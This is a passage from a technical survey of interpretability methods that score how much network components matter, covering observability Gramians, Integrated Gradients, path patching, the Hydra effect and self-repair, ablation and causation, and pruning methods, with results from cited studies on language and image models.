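How much a direction promotes its concept depends on responsiveness and alignment as well as capacity. Shafran and Geva steered with difference-of-means directions in 16,000 passages of web text and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect on the concept by 84 per cent and low responsiveness by 95 per cent, while low alignment could reverse it. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the last position had the highest capacity for the "green" direction, but its alignment was only 0.14. At the earlier word "green",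 alignment was 0.88, and the same step had 3.2 times as large a first-order effect on the probability of answering "green".

Capacity did help improve probes for steering. When Shafran and Geva restricted them to the 128 directions with the highest average capacity, the median steering score rose by 17 per cent in Llama and 118 per cent in Gemma, but median accuracy at detecting the concepts fell from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent. The unrestricted probes had evidently relied in part on directions that helped them recognise a concept but had little influence on the output.

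### Whether the data excite a direction

Control theory has a similar way to measure how strongly a system's internal state affects its output. For linear systems, the observability Gramian is a matrix with large entries for the state directions that are easy to observe from the outputs (*The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models*, 2025). A second matrix, the controllability Gramian, describes how easily inputs excite each direction.

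Hamadouche and Hussain (2026), in *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests*, adapt both matrices to neural networks. Their observability Gramian for a layer is

G_o = average over x of JᵀJ

so vᵀG_o v is the average squared change in the logits per unit step along v. This has the same form as G, with F replaced by the identity matrix and an average over inputs. (The Jacobian could also describe the next layer's values instead of the logits.)

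The choice of output metric affects the scores. If a step raises both logits in the two-token example by 0.2, JᵀJ gives a squared change of 0.08, while the Fisher version gives zero because the probabilities stay the same. JᵀJ also weights equal logit changes equally, even if one token is very unlikely and the other is likely.

Another version, in Moon's *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025), combines all hidden layers into one state but counts only the last hidden layer's direct effect on the output. Neurons in earlier layers, which make up most of the network, therefore have zero observability. In the five-component network, a to e would all have zero observability, even though e clearly affects the output.

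Neither capacity nor observability takes account of how much a direction varies in practice. The output may be very sensitive to a direction along which the activations barely move. Hamadouche and Hussain therefore add a reachability matrix G_c, the covariance of the layer's activations over the data, and combine the two:

B = G_c^½ G_o G_c^½

A scalar component's importance score is its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it. The score is 0.01 when the sensitivity is 100 and the variance is 0.0001, but 1 when both are 1.

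A similar product connects local sensitivity to mean ablation, which removes a component's deviation from its average. If G is about the same on every input and the deviations are small, the average KL divergence is half the component's variance times vᵀGv. Capacity per unit step leaves out the variance, so it can rank components differently from mean ablation even when the quadratic formula is accurate. This capacity also depends on the choice of coordinates, because stretching an axis changes which steps have length 1. The eigenvalues of B do not, because any linear change of coordinates affects G_c and G_o in ways that cancel.

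Hamadouche and Hussain tested the three matrices on a network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons that recognises handwritten digits. Covering 99.99 per cent of each matrix's total took 998 of the 1,024 directions for reachability alone, 661 for observability alone, and 277 for the balanced matrix. A smaller network with 277 hidden neurons reached an accuracy of 95.45 per cent, against 96.60 for the original. However, they took only the layer widths from the balanced matrix and trained the smaller network from scratch. The result is therefore evidence that 277 neurons are enough for the task, but little evidence about whether the original network relies on the chosen directions.

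### Directions in weight space

The same idea applies to directions in weight space, where moving along a direction changes many weights together in fixed proportions. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) look for directions that strongly affect the output on some inputs and hardly affect it on others. They expect each direction to correspond to a subnetwork that performs one part of the model's computation.

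They begin with a gradient with respect to the weights. The divergence of an output from itself has a gradient of zero, so they measure the divergence D between the output on x and a reference, the output y on another randomly chosen input. They then learn a set of low-rank directions such that a few of them are enough to approximately reconstruct the gradient for any pair. The importance of direction k for the input x is

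impact of k on x = average over y of | uₖ · ∇D( f(x), y ) |

where uₖ is a learned vector that extracts direction k's share of the gradient.

Chrisman and colleagues first tried the method on a small network that compresses five input features into two hidden neurons and then reconstructs them. The method found five directions, each almost parallel to the network's weights for one feature. The reconstructed gradients had a 19 per cent error, which they relate to interference between features that are active together. Moving the weights along one direction mainly changed the outputs on inputs where the corresponding feature was active, and moving them far enough switched the computation off. They caution that this is harder in models with a more complex loss landscape.

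This impact is a rate of change per unit step in the weights. It predicts the effect of a small edit, which can differ greatly from what the existing weights contribute.

### Saturation, products and paths

In the five-component network, the gradient for a is 0 at x = 1 because p is at its cap. Single ablation also gives 0 there, but the two measures differ at x = 0.6. At that input, a + b is 1.2, so the gradient for a is still 0, but setting a to zero reduces p from 1 to 0.6.

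| Component | Estimated fall, x = 0.6 | Actual fall, x = 0.6 | Path score, x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| b | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| e | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

The estimated fall is the gradient times the component's value. Zhang and Wang's second-order term would not improve this estimate, because p depends on a through a ReLU, which has no curvature on either side of its corner. Their error bound assumes a smooth function.

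Path methods such as Integrated Gradients address saturation by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual value, then multiplying by the change. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) illustrates this with the function 1 − e^(−5x). The function rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but its gradient at x = 1 is 0.034. Averaging the gradient over the interval gives 0.993.

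The last column of the table shows the scores this method gives when all five components of the network are raised together from 0 to 1. The gradient for a is 1 until a and b both reach 0.5 and 0 after that, so a scores 0.5. The scores match the regression weights for removing half the components at random, and they add up to 2, the rise in the output.

The result still depends on the path and the baseline. If a rises first and b follows, a scores 1 and b scores 0. If both start at 0.5, p is already at its cap and both score 0. If b stays at 1 while a rises from 0, a scores 0, which is the exact effect of ablating a alone. Integration therefore makes the estimate accurate for a given intervention, but the researcher has to choose the intervention. Compute is another obstacle, since Zhang and Wang put Integrated Gradients at about 25 GPU-days per task for models with eight billion parameters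 or more.

Gradients can also mislead when weights multiply one another, as they do along a path through several layers. For example, if the output is g = w₁w₂w₃ with weights 0.5, 1 and 4, then g = 2. The gradient for each weight is the product of the other two, which gives 4, 2 and 0.5, so the smallest weight ranks first and the largest last. This ranking is correct for small edits, since adding 0.1 to the smallest weight raises the output by 0.4, while adding it to the largest raises the output by only 0.05.

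But all three weights are equally necessary, because setting any of them to zero makes the output 0. Multiplying each gradient by its weight reflects this by giving 2 for all three. Optimal Brain Damage also gives them equal saliencies if the loss is half the squared error and the correct output is 2. Integrating each gradient with respect to its weight, as all the weights rise in proportion from zero, gives each weight a score of 2/3.

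Ranking weights by size, whether largest or smallest first, would treat two networks differently even when they compute the same thing. For example, halving the weight of 4 and doubling the weight of 0.5 leaves the output unchanged.

Integration makes no difference for c, because its two contributions cancel at every point of the path. Only a measure that treats q and r separately can detect the effect of c.

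## Direct effects, indirect effects and compensation by later components

Component c affects the output both directly and through later components, and these two effects cancel. Researchers measure each effect separately by changing a component and controlling which later components can respond.

McGrath and colleagues define three effects of changing a component Z from its normal value z to another value z′. Let u be the input, Y the quantity of interest, M all the other variables in the network, and m(u) the values they normally take on u. Then

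total effect = Y(u | do(Z = z′)) − Y(u)

direct effect = Y(u | do(Z = z′, M = m(u))) − Y(u)

indirect effect = Y(u | do(Z = z, M = m̃)) − Y(u)

For the total effect, everything after Z responds to the change. For the direct effect, all other variables keep their normal values, so the change reaches Y only if Y's equation contains Z. For the indirect effect, Z keeps its normal value while the others take their ablation values m̃. The formula in the paper takes m̃ from a run on a different input, which also changes variables that don't depend on Z. Below, m̃ instead comes from a run in which only Z has changed, which isolates the effect that passes through later components.

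The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. If Y = Z · M and M = Z, changing Z from 1 to 0 has a direct effect of −1 and an indirect effect of −1, but the total effect is also −1. In a transformer, they do add up if the experimenter fixes the divisor used in normalisation, the step where the network divides the residual stream by its overall size before computing the logits. The logits are then a sum of direct contributions from all the layers, so any change in the logits is the sum of the changes in those contributions.

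This makes it possible to measure direct effects with little compute, using a method called direct logit attribution. The experimenter divides a component's output by the normalization divisor from the normal run, then multiplies it by the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits. McGrath and colleagues show that the result equals the component's direct effect under zero ablation. Only components at the token position where the model makes its prediction can have a direct effect, because output from earlier positions has to pass through an attention head first.

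In the five-component network, components a to e have a direct effect of zero on y, because the equation for y contains only p, q, r and s. Separating the two effects of c requires a method that follows individual paths.

### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in 2022 to measure how one attention head affects another. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching*, extended it to any set of paths through a network. For a component C and a single reader R, the procedure comes to four steps:

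1. Run the network on the reference input and store every activation.
2. Choose a new value for C, for example by running the network on a second input.
3. Recompute R with the new value of C, keeping everything else that R takes in at its stored value.
4. Run the reference input again with R's new output in place, and let everything after R respond.

C itself keeps its reference value in the last step, so its other readers see no change.

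Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues handle many paths at once by copying parts of the computation graph. When several components read the same value, they give each component its own copy of that value, and they continue backwards until every path starts from its own copy of the input. The experimenter can then feed the reference input x_r to some paths and the second input x_c to others.

For example, take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that computes A = f₀(x) + x and then outputs f₁(A) + A. To test whether f₁ makes any use of what f₀ writes, the experimenter computes

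f₁( f₀(x_c) + x_r ) + f₀(x_r) + x_r

and compares it with the normal output on x_r. Only the path from f₀ into f₁ carries the second input.

Applied to c at x = 1, with 0 as the new value, the method gives:

| Paths that carry the change | q | r | y | Change in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| through q only | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| through r only | 1 | 0 | 3 | +1 |
| both | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Path patching can also test an explanation of a whole mechanism. Induction heads continue repeated text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", for example, they promote "athan". In the simplest account, an earlier head marks each token with the one before it, and the induction head attends to the token whose mark matches the current token. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this account in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. They patched every path into the two induction heads except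 those included in the account. On their scale, 0 per cent is as bad as patching both heads entirely, and 100 per cent means no change in the loss on any token. The account scored 28.2 per cent, which suggests that it identified the right heads but left out paths on which most of their effect depended.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues used direct and total effects to study how a language model responds when one of its layers is ablated. They used a Chinchilla model with 32 layers and 7 billion parameters, and gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named player is known for. On each prompt, they ablated each attention and MLP layer in turn at the last token, using activations from 15 other prompts. The total effect was the resulting change in the logit of the model's top prediction, relative to the average logit.

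For most prompts and layers, a layer's direct effect was larger than its total effect. The total effect was expected to be at least as large, since removing a layer destroys its own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. The two measures correlated poorly except in late layers.

Looking at each layer's direct contribution before and after an ablation showed why. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the predicted token. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. At the same time, later MLP layers that normally push the top prediction down pushed less. To put a number on the response, they added up the changes in direct effect across all later layers:

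compensatory effect = sum over later layers of (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before)

Compensation matched the lost direct effect most closely at layer 23, with 92 per cent of the variance explained. It was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Attention layers supplied most of the compensation when early layers were ablated, but at layer 23 nearly all of it came from MLPs that lowered the logit less than they had before the ablation.

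Two small circuits show how direct and total effects can differ. In both, x = u and y = x + f. In the first, called erasure, f = −x, so y is always 0. In the second, called self-repair, f is 0 as long as x = u and becomes u if an ablation sets x to 0, so y equals u either way. With u = 1, setting x to 0 has a direct effect of −1 and a total effect of 0 in both circuits.

The same pair of scores should be interpreted differently in the two circuits. In the erasure circuit, x never affects the output, so the total effect describes the intact circuit correctly. In the self-repair circuit, x supplies the entire output until it is removed, so the direct effect is the better description. Component c resembles the erasure circuit because r cancels what q adds. Components a and b fit neither case. Setting a to 0 leaves b unchanged, and the total effect is zero only because p was already at its cap.

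Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup behaviour comes from dropout, a training method that switches off random units. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because they found backup behaviour in a model trained without dropout.

### Self-repair in later studies

Recent experiments confirm that later components offset part of many ablations, but the amount varies with the model. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated the attention heads that retrieve the right name in the IOI task and divided the outcome into parts:

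H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution that the ablated heads lose, and H is the fall in the correct name's logit relative to the other name's. R comes from copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of a name the model is about to repeat. When the retrieval signal weakens, they lower it less. B is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and N is the change due to normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, ablating ten heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair, including 0.32 from weaker suppression (R) and 0.51 from the other heads and MLPs (B).

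They then compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. When the ablation removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution, the 410-million-parameter model compensated fully, while in the 12-billion-parameter model about 0.38 logits of the reduction reached the output. The smaller model had more suppression to release, about 1.1 logits on a normal run compared with 0.2 in the larger one.

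A second experiment froze the responding heads at their normal outputs to measure how much their responses had helped preserve the prediction. All values are in logits, and a negative loss means that the margin rose.

| Model | Direct loss | Output loss | Output loss, backup heads frozen | Output loss, backup and suppression heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
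| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

Freezing the backup heads in the 12-billion-parameter model caused a loss of 0.30 logits, although the net response of all its remaining attention heads was only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that helpful and harmful responses may partly cancel in the net figure, but they did not test this. Their results come from template sentences for a single task. When they compressed the heads' weights instead of ablating them in a second model family, OPT, the share of the loss that reached the output also rose overall with model size.

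The name "self-repair" may be misleading. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later components oppose a component on every normal run. On this view, ablating the component removes what they were opposing, and they do not react to the damage.

The shape of the response can separate these two accounts. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal falls below some level, while a standing opposition should shrink in proportion to the signal. Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, which had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. The experimenters set these core neurons to a series of values between the one for a true statement and the one for its false counterpart. They described each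 value by a dose λ, which is 1 at the normal value, 0 halfway and −1 at the opposite value, and fitted a line to the contribution of each later direction r:

contribution of r = own + γλ

If γ is negative, r supports the verdict more as the core's signal weakens. Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two further doses with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model.

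These results favour a gradual response over a switch, though Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit equally well. They also chose in advance directions that promote or suppress words about truth, so the proportions may not hold for components in general.

The dose scale also shows that an ordinary ablation can push a neuron past its value for the opposite verdict instead of just removing its signal. Suppose a neuron's value is 4 on a true statement and 2 on the false version. The midpoint is 3, so setting the neuron to 0 gives a dose of −3, while the false version's dose is only −1. Any compensation measured after such an ablation is partly a response to the overshoot.

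In GPT-2 small, the evidence for backup heads is older and more detailed. According to *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing the three heads that normally write the correct name reduces that name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while eight documented backup heads raise their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backups at their normal outputs lowers the lead by a further 0.57 logits. These eight heads were already partly active before any heads were removed, although the paper describes such backups as dormant, and their response grew as more of the main heads were removed. Both facts are consistent with a proportional response. Ahmad and colleagues found a proportional response in seven of the ten heads they could test on this task, always with a negative slope.

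The dispute matters for scoring because it involves the same choice as the one between the two small circuits. A head's direct effect overstates what the head adds to a normal prediction if later components always oppose it, while its total effect understates that contribution if later components take over only after the head is removed.

Adjacent layers often oppose each other on normal runs. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what adjacent layers write to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens, without ablating anything. In five of seven model families, the average cosine similarity between adjacent layers' outputs was about −0.2. If the two outputs have equal length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. Layers further apart showed no such pattern. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output,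 the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

The pattern is absent in untrained models and appears during pretraining. It is also absent in GPT-2, so it cannot explain self-repair there. Patrawala and colleagues did not test whether it explains the response to ablation in the other model families. Where the pattern occurs, a layer's direct contribution includes material that the next layer removes.

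### Why direct contributions favour late layers

In the model McGrath and colleagues studied, early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. Ranking layers by direct effect therefore places them near the bottom, even though removing them does a lot of damage.

Some of Oskin's measurements help explain this. In a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, a vector written before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the time it reached the readout, the final step that produces the logits, while one written in the last third of the layers kept up to eight tenths. The readout also poorly reflects what components pass to one another. When Oskin scored the writing component through the readout and the reading component in the terms of its own layer, the correlation between them was only −0.02. Scoring both in the reading component's terms raised the correlation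 to 0.28 and beat a random control in 76 per cent of cases.

Late components therefore have an advantage in direct scores, regardless of how much the model depends on them. Ahmad and colleagues think this bias has also distorted research on self-repair. Earlier studies used direct logit attribution to look for compensation, and they found compensating components only in late layers.

### Causes that ablation misses

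In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) traces several of these difficulties to the theory of causation behind ablation. In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis proposed that an event E causally depends on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and E would not have occurred had C not occurred. Ablation tests the second condition. Researchers usually ablate one component at a time and keep those whose removal changes the output by more than some threshold.

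A problem arises when an effect has several causes, each sufficient on its own. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and both rocks hit it. The bottle would have broken even if only one of them had thrown, so by the second condition neither throw broke it. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and a and b are an example of it at x = 1.

Mueller argues that networks are likely to contain such cases, because a layer has many neurons that act at once and engineers can often remove a large share of a network's weights with little loss of performance. If they do, ablating one component at a time systematically misses causes. Some kinds of information may also be stored more redundantly than others, which would make a list of important components biased as well as incomplete.

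One objection is that this treats causes as all or nothing, whereas effects in a network come in degrees. A redundant component might still have a small effect that a careful experiment could detect. Mueller replies that researchers reduce effects to a yes or no whenever they apply a threshold, and that a small effect can fall below it. But Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when several components serve the same purpose, their effects usually add up.

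Backup heads are instead a case of what philosophers call preemption. For example, Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's rock would have broken a moment later. Mueller says that single ablation finds the first cause and misses the second, but it finds the first only if the backup is imperfect. In the self-repair circuit above, the backup restores the output completely, so ablating x has no effect and single ablation misses both causes. In the real models studied so far, compensation is usually incomplete, which makes the first cause easier to detect. Ablating the main heads in GPT-2 small, for instance, still has an effect of 0.28 logits.

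### Removing, restoring and removing together

Lewis's first condition suggests another test, which is to insert a component's active value where the component is inactive, instead of removing the component where it is active. Mueller recommends doing both, as do Heimersheim and Nanda, and counting a component as a cause if either intervention changes the behaviour.

Removing a at x = 1 has no effect, but inserting a = 1 at x = 0 raises the output, as shown earlier. The reverse would happen if p were ReLU(a + b − 1), which needs both inputs. Removing a at x = 1 would then lower p to 0, and inserting a = 1 at x = 0 would have no effect.

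Inserting a value creates the state a = 1, b = 0, which no input to this network can produce. The test therefore shows an effect that a can have, but a may not have that effect on any real input.

The other reply is to remove several components together. Testing every combination soon becomes impossible: GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but these form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. *Conditional Co-Ablation* avoids the search by starting from a set S that the researcher already believes to be important. It measures the effect of removing each other component u twice, with S in place and with S gone, and ranks components by the difference:

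score of u = effect of removing u after S − effect of removing u alone

where the effect is the size of the change in the logits, weighted by the Fisher matrix of the original output.

The table applies all three tests to the small network. In the last column, S consists of a.

| Component | Removed at x = 1 | Inserted at x = 0 | Removed at x = 1, after a |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | +1 | |
| b | 0 | +1 | −1 |
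| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| e | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Only b gains importance once a is removed. On the intact network at x = 1, b and d both have activation 1, gradient 0 and ablation effect 0, so no score computed from these three numbers can distinguish b, a perfect backup, from d, whose output nothing reads. The paper proves this result in general.

On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the method identified the eight documented backup heads with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance. The best method that uses only the intact model scored 0.665. When the researchers instead started by removing other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on how much damage is done.

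Evidence from other settings is weaker. In eleven of twelve tests, which covered four kinds of mechanism, the ranking agreed with the repair that each component actually carried, but the average rank correlation across all twelve was only 0.123. In all eight of the other models tested, the heads selected by the ranking filled gaps in a circuit better than random heads did. In five of those models, they also did better than the next-best heads of the same type.

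Starting from a known set also limits what the method can find. It suits preemption, where the first cause can usually be detected. With overdetermination, as Mueller points out, there may be no starting point, because a researcher who ablates a and b separately measures zero effect both times and has no reason to put either in S. Inserting values can provide a starting point, which is a good reason to use the two replies together.

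None of the three tests detects c, because all of them change q and r together.

### Chains of causes

Lewis tried to handle cases like preemption by defining a cause as the start of a chain in which each event depends on the one before. This assumes that causation carries over from link to link, but dependence does not always carry over. In an example that Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

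Component c has the same structure. Changing c changes q, and changing q changes y, yet changing c leaves y where it was.

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern gave conditions under which A causes C whenever A causes B and B causes C. It is enough that A can bring about every value of B and that every path from A to C passes through B. The chain from component e through s meets both conditions. Component c can set q to any value q takes, but the chain through q fails the second condition because another path runs through r. Mueller expects most chains in large networks to fail, because many neurons affect each value and many paths bypass it. The whole residual stream after a layer would qualify as a bottleneck, but it is too large to interpret as a single step.

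Researchers tracing a circuit face a trade-off in choosing which components to keep. If they keep only those that change the output, they leave out steps that explain how the included ones arise, but if they keep every component that changes another, they include nearly all of them.

Mueller illustrates this with Pythia-70M, which can continue a numbered list. An earlier study had traced the behaviour to a learned direction in the fourth layer that promotes the next number, but had found nothing that fed into it. Mueller repeated the search but measured effects on that direction's activation instead of on the output. In successive layers, the new circuit contained directions that respond to single numbers, then to lists of numbers, then to increasing lists. It also contained directions that respond to numbered citations in square brackets, which were common in the sampled text and may have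 little to do with counting. Mueller therefore recommends keeping such local effects but looking for them in more varied text.

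## Importance as what later components can observe

Mueller's second search in Pythia-70M measured effects on one later direction instead of on the output. A researcher can do the same with any set of readers. The importance of a component for those readers is the expected distance between what they compute with an intervention on the component and what they compute without it:

importance of C for 𝓡 = average over x and v of the sum over R in 𝓡 of δ( R(x), R(x | do(C = v)) )

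Here 𝓡 is the chosen set of readers, R(x) is what reader R computes on input x, and δ is a distance, such as the squared difference. Several published measures fit this pattern, but the general definition is a simple formalisation that does not come from any source.

An intervention makes an observable change if it alters what at least one of the chosen readers computes. If that change then alters the output or a specified behaviour, the change is also used. Setting c to 0 in the five-component network changes q and r but not y, so the change is observable but not used.

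The researcher also has to decide whether components between C and a reader may respond. Path patching can hold them fixed, while Mohapatra and Bassett let them respond. To measure the influence of one site on a later one, they shift the first site by two standard deviations in each direction and compute

influence = (z⁺ − z⁻) / 4

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the later site's activations after the upward and the downward shift. The result has a sign, so positive and negative effects on different prompts cancel in the average. A later site that moves the same way after both shifts gets zero. A squared distance avoids both problems but doesn't show the direction of the effect.

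### What a reader receives, picks up and computes

Most readers multiply what they receive by a set of weights and then apply a nonlinear function. If a reader receives the vector h and computes φ(Wh), an intervention that changes h by Δh can be scored at three points:

change in input = ‖Δh‖²

change picked up by the weights = ‖WΔh‖²

change in the reader's output = ‖φ(W(h + Δh)) − φ(Wh)‖²

The table gives all three for the five-component network at x = 1, summed over readers, with the squared change in y for comparison.

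| Intervention | Readers' input | Picked up by weights | Readers' output | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a to 2 and b to 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c to 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| d to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| e to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Setting a to 0 changes the argument of p's ReLU, 1 − a − b, from −1 to 0. The ReLU outputs 0 for both values, so p stays at 1. Here the change passes through p's weights, but the nonlinearity removes it. Raising a to 2 and lowering b to 0 changes both of p's inputs but not their sum, so the two changes cancel before they reach the ReLU.

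The change in input is nearly useless as a score in a transformer because every later component receives the whole residual stream. Anything written to the stream changes the input of all of them, even if none has weights that respond to it. Component d scores zero in the first column only because no later component receives it as input. If q received the whole layer as a vector, with a weight of zero on d, setting d to 0 would change q's input by 1.

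The second column, which measures what the weights pick up, is more informative because it separates the backups a and b from d. Activation, gradient and single ablation together cannot do this at x = 1. But the measure can give a high score to a change that never matters, such as one that moves a ReLU's argument from −100 to −99 when no input brings the argument near zero.

An attention head has separate weights for its queries, keys and values (the vectors it copies from other tokens), and *Circuit Fingerprints* scores each separately. For the keys, it finds the direction in the residual stream that carries the difference between two answers into the head's key computation, then calculates how much of the signal along that direction came from each earlier component.

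How much of a change reaches the output of a later component that picks it up depends on the context. Mohapatra and Bassett fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B on questions about whether two arrows were both present in a graph. The first arrow was always absent, so the correct answer was "false". They then changed an early head's output by adding the shift that normally signals that the first arrow is present. When the second arrow was present, so that the answer depended on the first, the mean squared response of a later head was 1.40 times as large in Gemma and 1.53 times as large in Qwen as when the second arrow was absent.

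### A quadratic form for the next layer

For small changes, one matrix gives the score of every direction in a layer. Let J be the Jacobian of the readers' values with respect to the layer's activations h. Then

G_next = average over x of JᵀJ

and vᵀG_next v is the average squared change in the readers per unit step along v. This is the observability Gramian described earlier, with the next layer in place of the logits.

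In the five-component network, this form gives c a score of 2, because a unit step in c moves q and r by one unit each. The same calculation at the output gives c a score of 0. Component d scores 0 in both calculations, and e scores 1 in both.

The scores of a and b depend on where the researcher reads the values. Before the ReLU, J is the weight matrix, so a and b score 1 on every input. After the ReLU, they score 0 at x = 1, where p is at its cap, and 1 at x = 0.25, where p is below its cap. If these two inputs are equally common, their average score after the ReLU is 0.5.

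Unlike scores for single components, the matrix also covers combinations of components. Before the ReLU, raising both a and b by one unit scores 4, and raising one while lowering the other by one unit scores 0.

Averaging over inputs is risky when the Jacobian varies a lot between contexts. Mohapatra and Bassett estimated linear maps from changes in one head to changes in a later head, one map for each of two tasks on the same prompt, and used them to predict the later head's response to a separate intervention. Using the map for the current task instead of the average of the two reduced mean squared error by 53.6 per cent in Gemma but only 5.0 per cent in Qwen. An average may therefore be adequate in some models but misleading in others.

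### Pruning by the next layer's response

Engineers were using next-layer scores to prune networks well before most current work on interpretability. In a convolutional network for images, each filter in a layer produces one channel of the next layer's input. *ThiNet* (Luo, Wu and Lin, 2017) removes the filters whose removal changes the next layer's output least.

They sample values from the next layer, before its ReLU, and split each into the contributions of the channels. The damage from removing a set T of channels is

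damage(T) = sum over samples of ( sum over j in T of x̂ⱼ )²

where x̂ⱼ is channel j's contribution to the sampled value. Testing every set would take too long, so the method adds one channel at a time, always the one that increases the damage least. It then rescales the remaining channels by linear regression to restore the next layer's values as closely as possible, and fine-tunes the network.

Because the inner sum comes before the square, two channels that cancel within one value can be removed together without damage. But cancellation between different values in the next layer does not reduce the damage. In the five-component network at x = 1, the damage is 0 for d, 1 for a, b or e, and 2 for c. The method would first remove d, e and one of a and b, which lowers the output from 2 to 1. Removing c instead of e would have left the output at 2.

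Luo and colleagues assume that such cases are rare enough for the next layer's error to predict the network's accuracy. Their tests partly support this. In a VGG-16 network trained to recognise 200 species of birds, they removed 60 per cent of the first layer's filters and measured accuracy before fine-tuning.

| How the filters were chosen | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Smallest weights removed | 40.99 |
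| Random | 51.26 |
| Next-layer damage | 68.24 |
| Next-layer damage, with rescaling | 70.75 |

In this test, choosing filters by the size of their own weights did worse than choosing at random. The advantage of the next-layer criterion was much smaller after fine-tuning on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 categories. Removing half of the filters in the first ten layers raised accuracy by 1.46 percentage points with the next-layer criterion and 1.01 points with the weight-size criterion. Fine-tuning can compensate for a poor choice of filters, so accuracy afterwards is weak evidence about which filters the original network relied on.

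### The Local Interaction Basis

ThiNet keeps or removes whole channels. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) instead look for new directions in each layer and drop those that have no effect on the next layer. They work backwards from the final layer, applying two steps at each layer.

The first step centres the activations, drops directions along which they hardly vary, and rescales the rest so that each has a variance of 1. The second step takes the Jacobian J of the next layer's new features with respect to these rescaled activations and computes

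M = average over x of JᵀJ

The eigenvectors of M become the layer's new directions. The method drops directions with eigenvalues near zero and multiplies each remaining direction by the square root of its eigenvalue. An eigenvalue combines how much the activations vary along a direction with how strongly the next layer responds to that direction, as in the balanced matrix of Hamadouche and Hussain.

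Bushnaq and colleagues measure the connection between two features in adjacent layers with Integrated Gradients, using the later feature as the output. They square the result, average it over the data and take the square root. Squaring prevents positive and negative effects on different inputs from cancelling.

They compared the new basis with one from principal component analysis (PCA), which chooses directions only by how much the activations vary. In five small transformers trained to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, they looked for directions in a middle layer that earlier features affected but that had no visible effect on later ones. They counted 14 in the PCA basis and 3 in the new one by inspecting graphs, and they call this a rough measure.

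The method also worked on five small image classifiers with ten categories. In all five, the new basis needed fewer connections than PCA to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. A single direction in the final layer separated animals from vehicles almost as well as the full output, with a score of 0.932 against 0.946, where 0.5 is chance. Setting the value along this direction to its average for the correct group raised accuracy from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent. This intervention supplies part of the right answer, so the gain mainly confirms that the network uses the direction to tell the groups apart.

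The results on language models were weak. In GPT-2 small, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80 to 95 per cent of the connections with either basis before the loss rose by 0.1. The new basis allowed slightly more removals, but the difference was noisy. Its first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, while a random sample of the others was hard to interpret. In TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model, the new basis consistently needed fewer connections in the attention and MLP layers.

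Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the method does not achieve its aim on language models. They suspect they were wrong to assume that there are no more features than dimensions. If so, each direction mixes several features, and its score combines their effects. The tests measured whether the basis was interpretable and sparsely connected, so they are not strong evidence against next-layer sensitivity as a measure of importance. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), later work in the same line, looks for directions in the weights instead of the activations.

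### What layers compute only together

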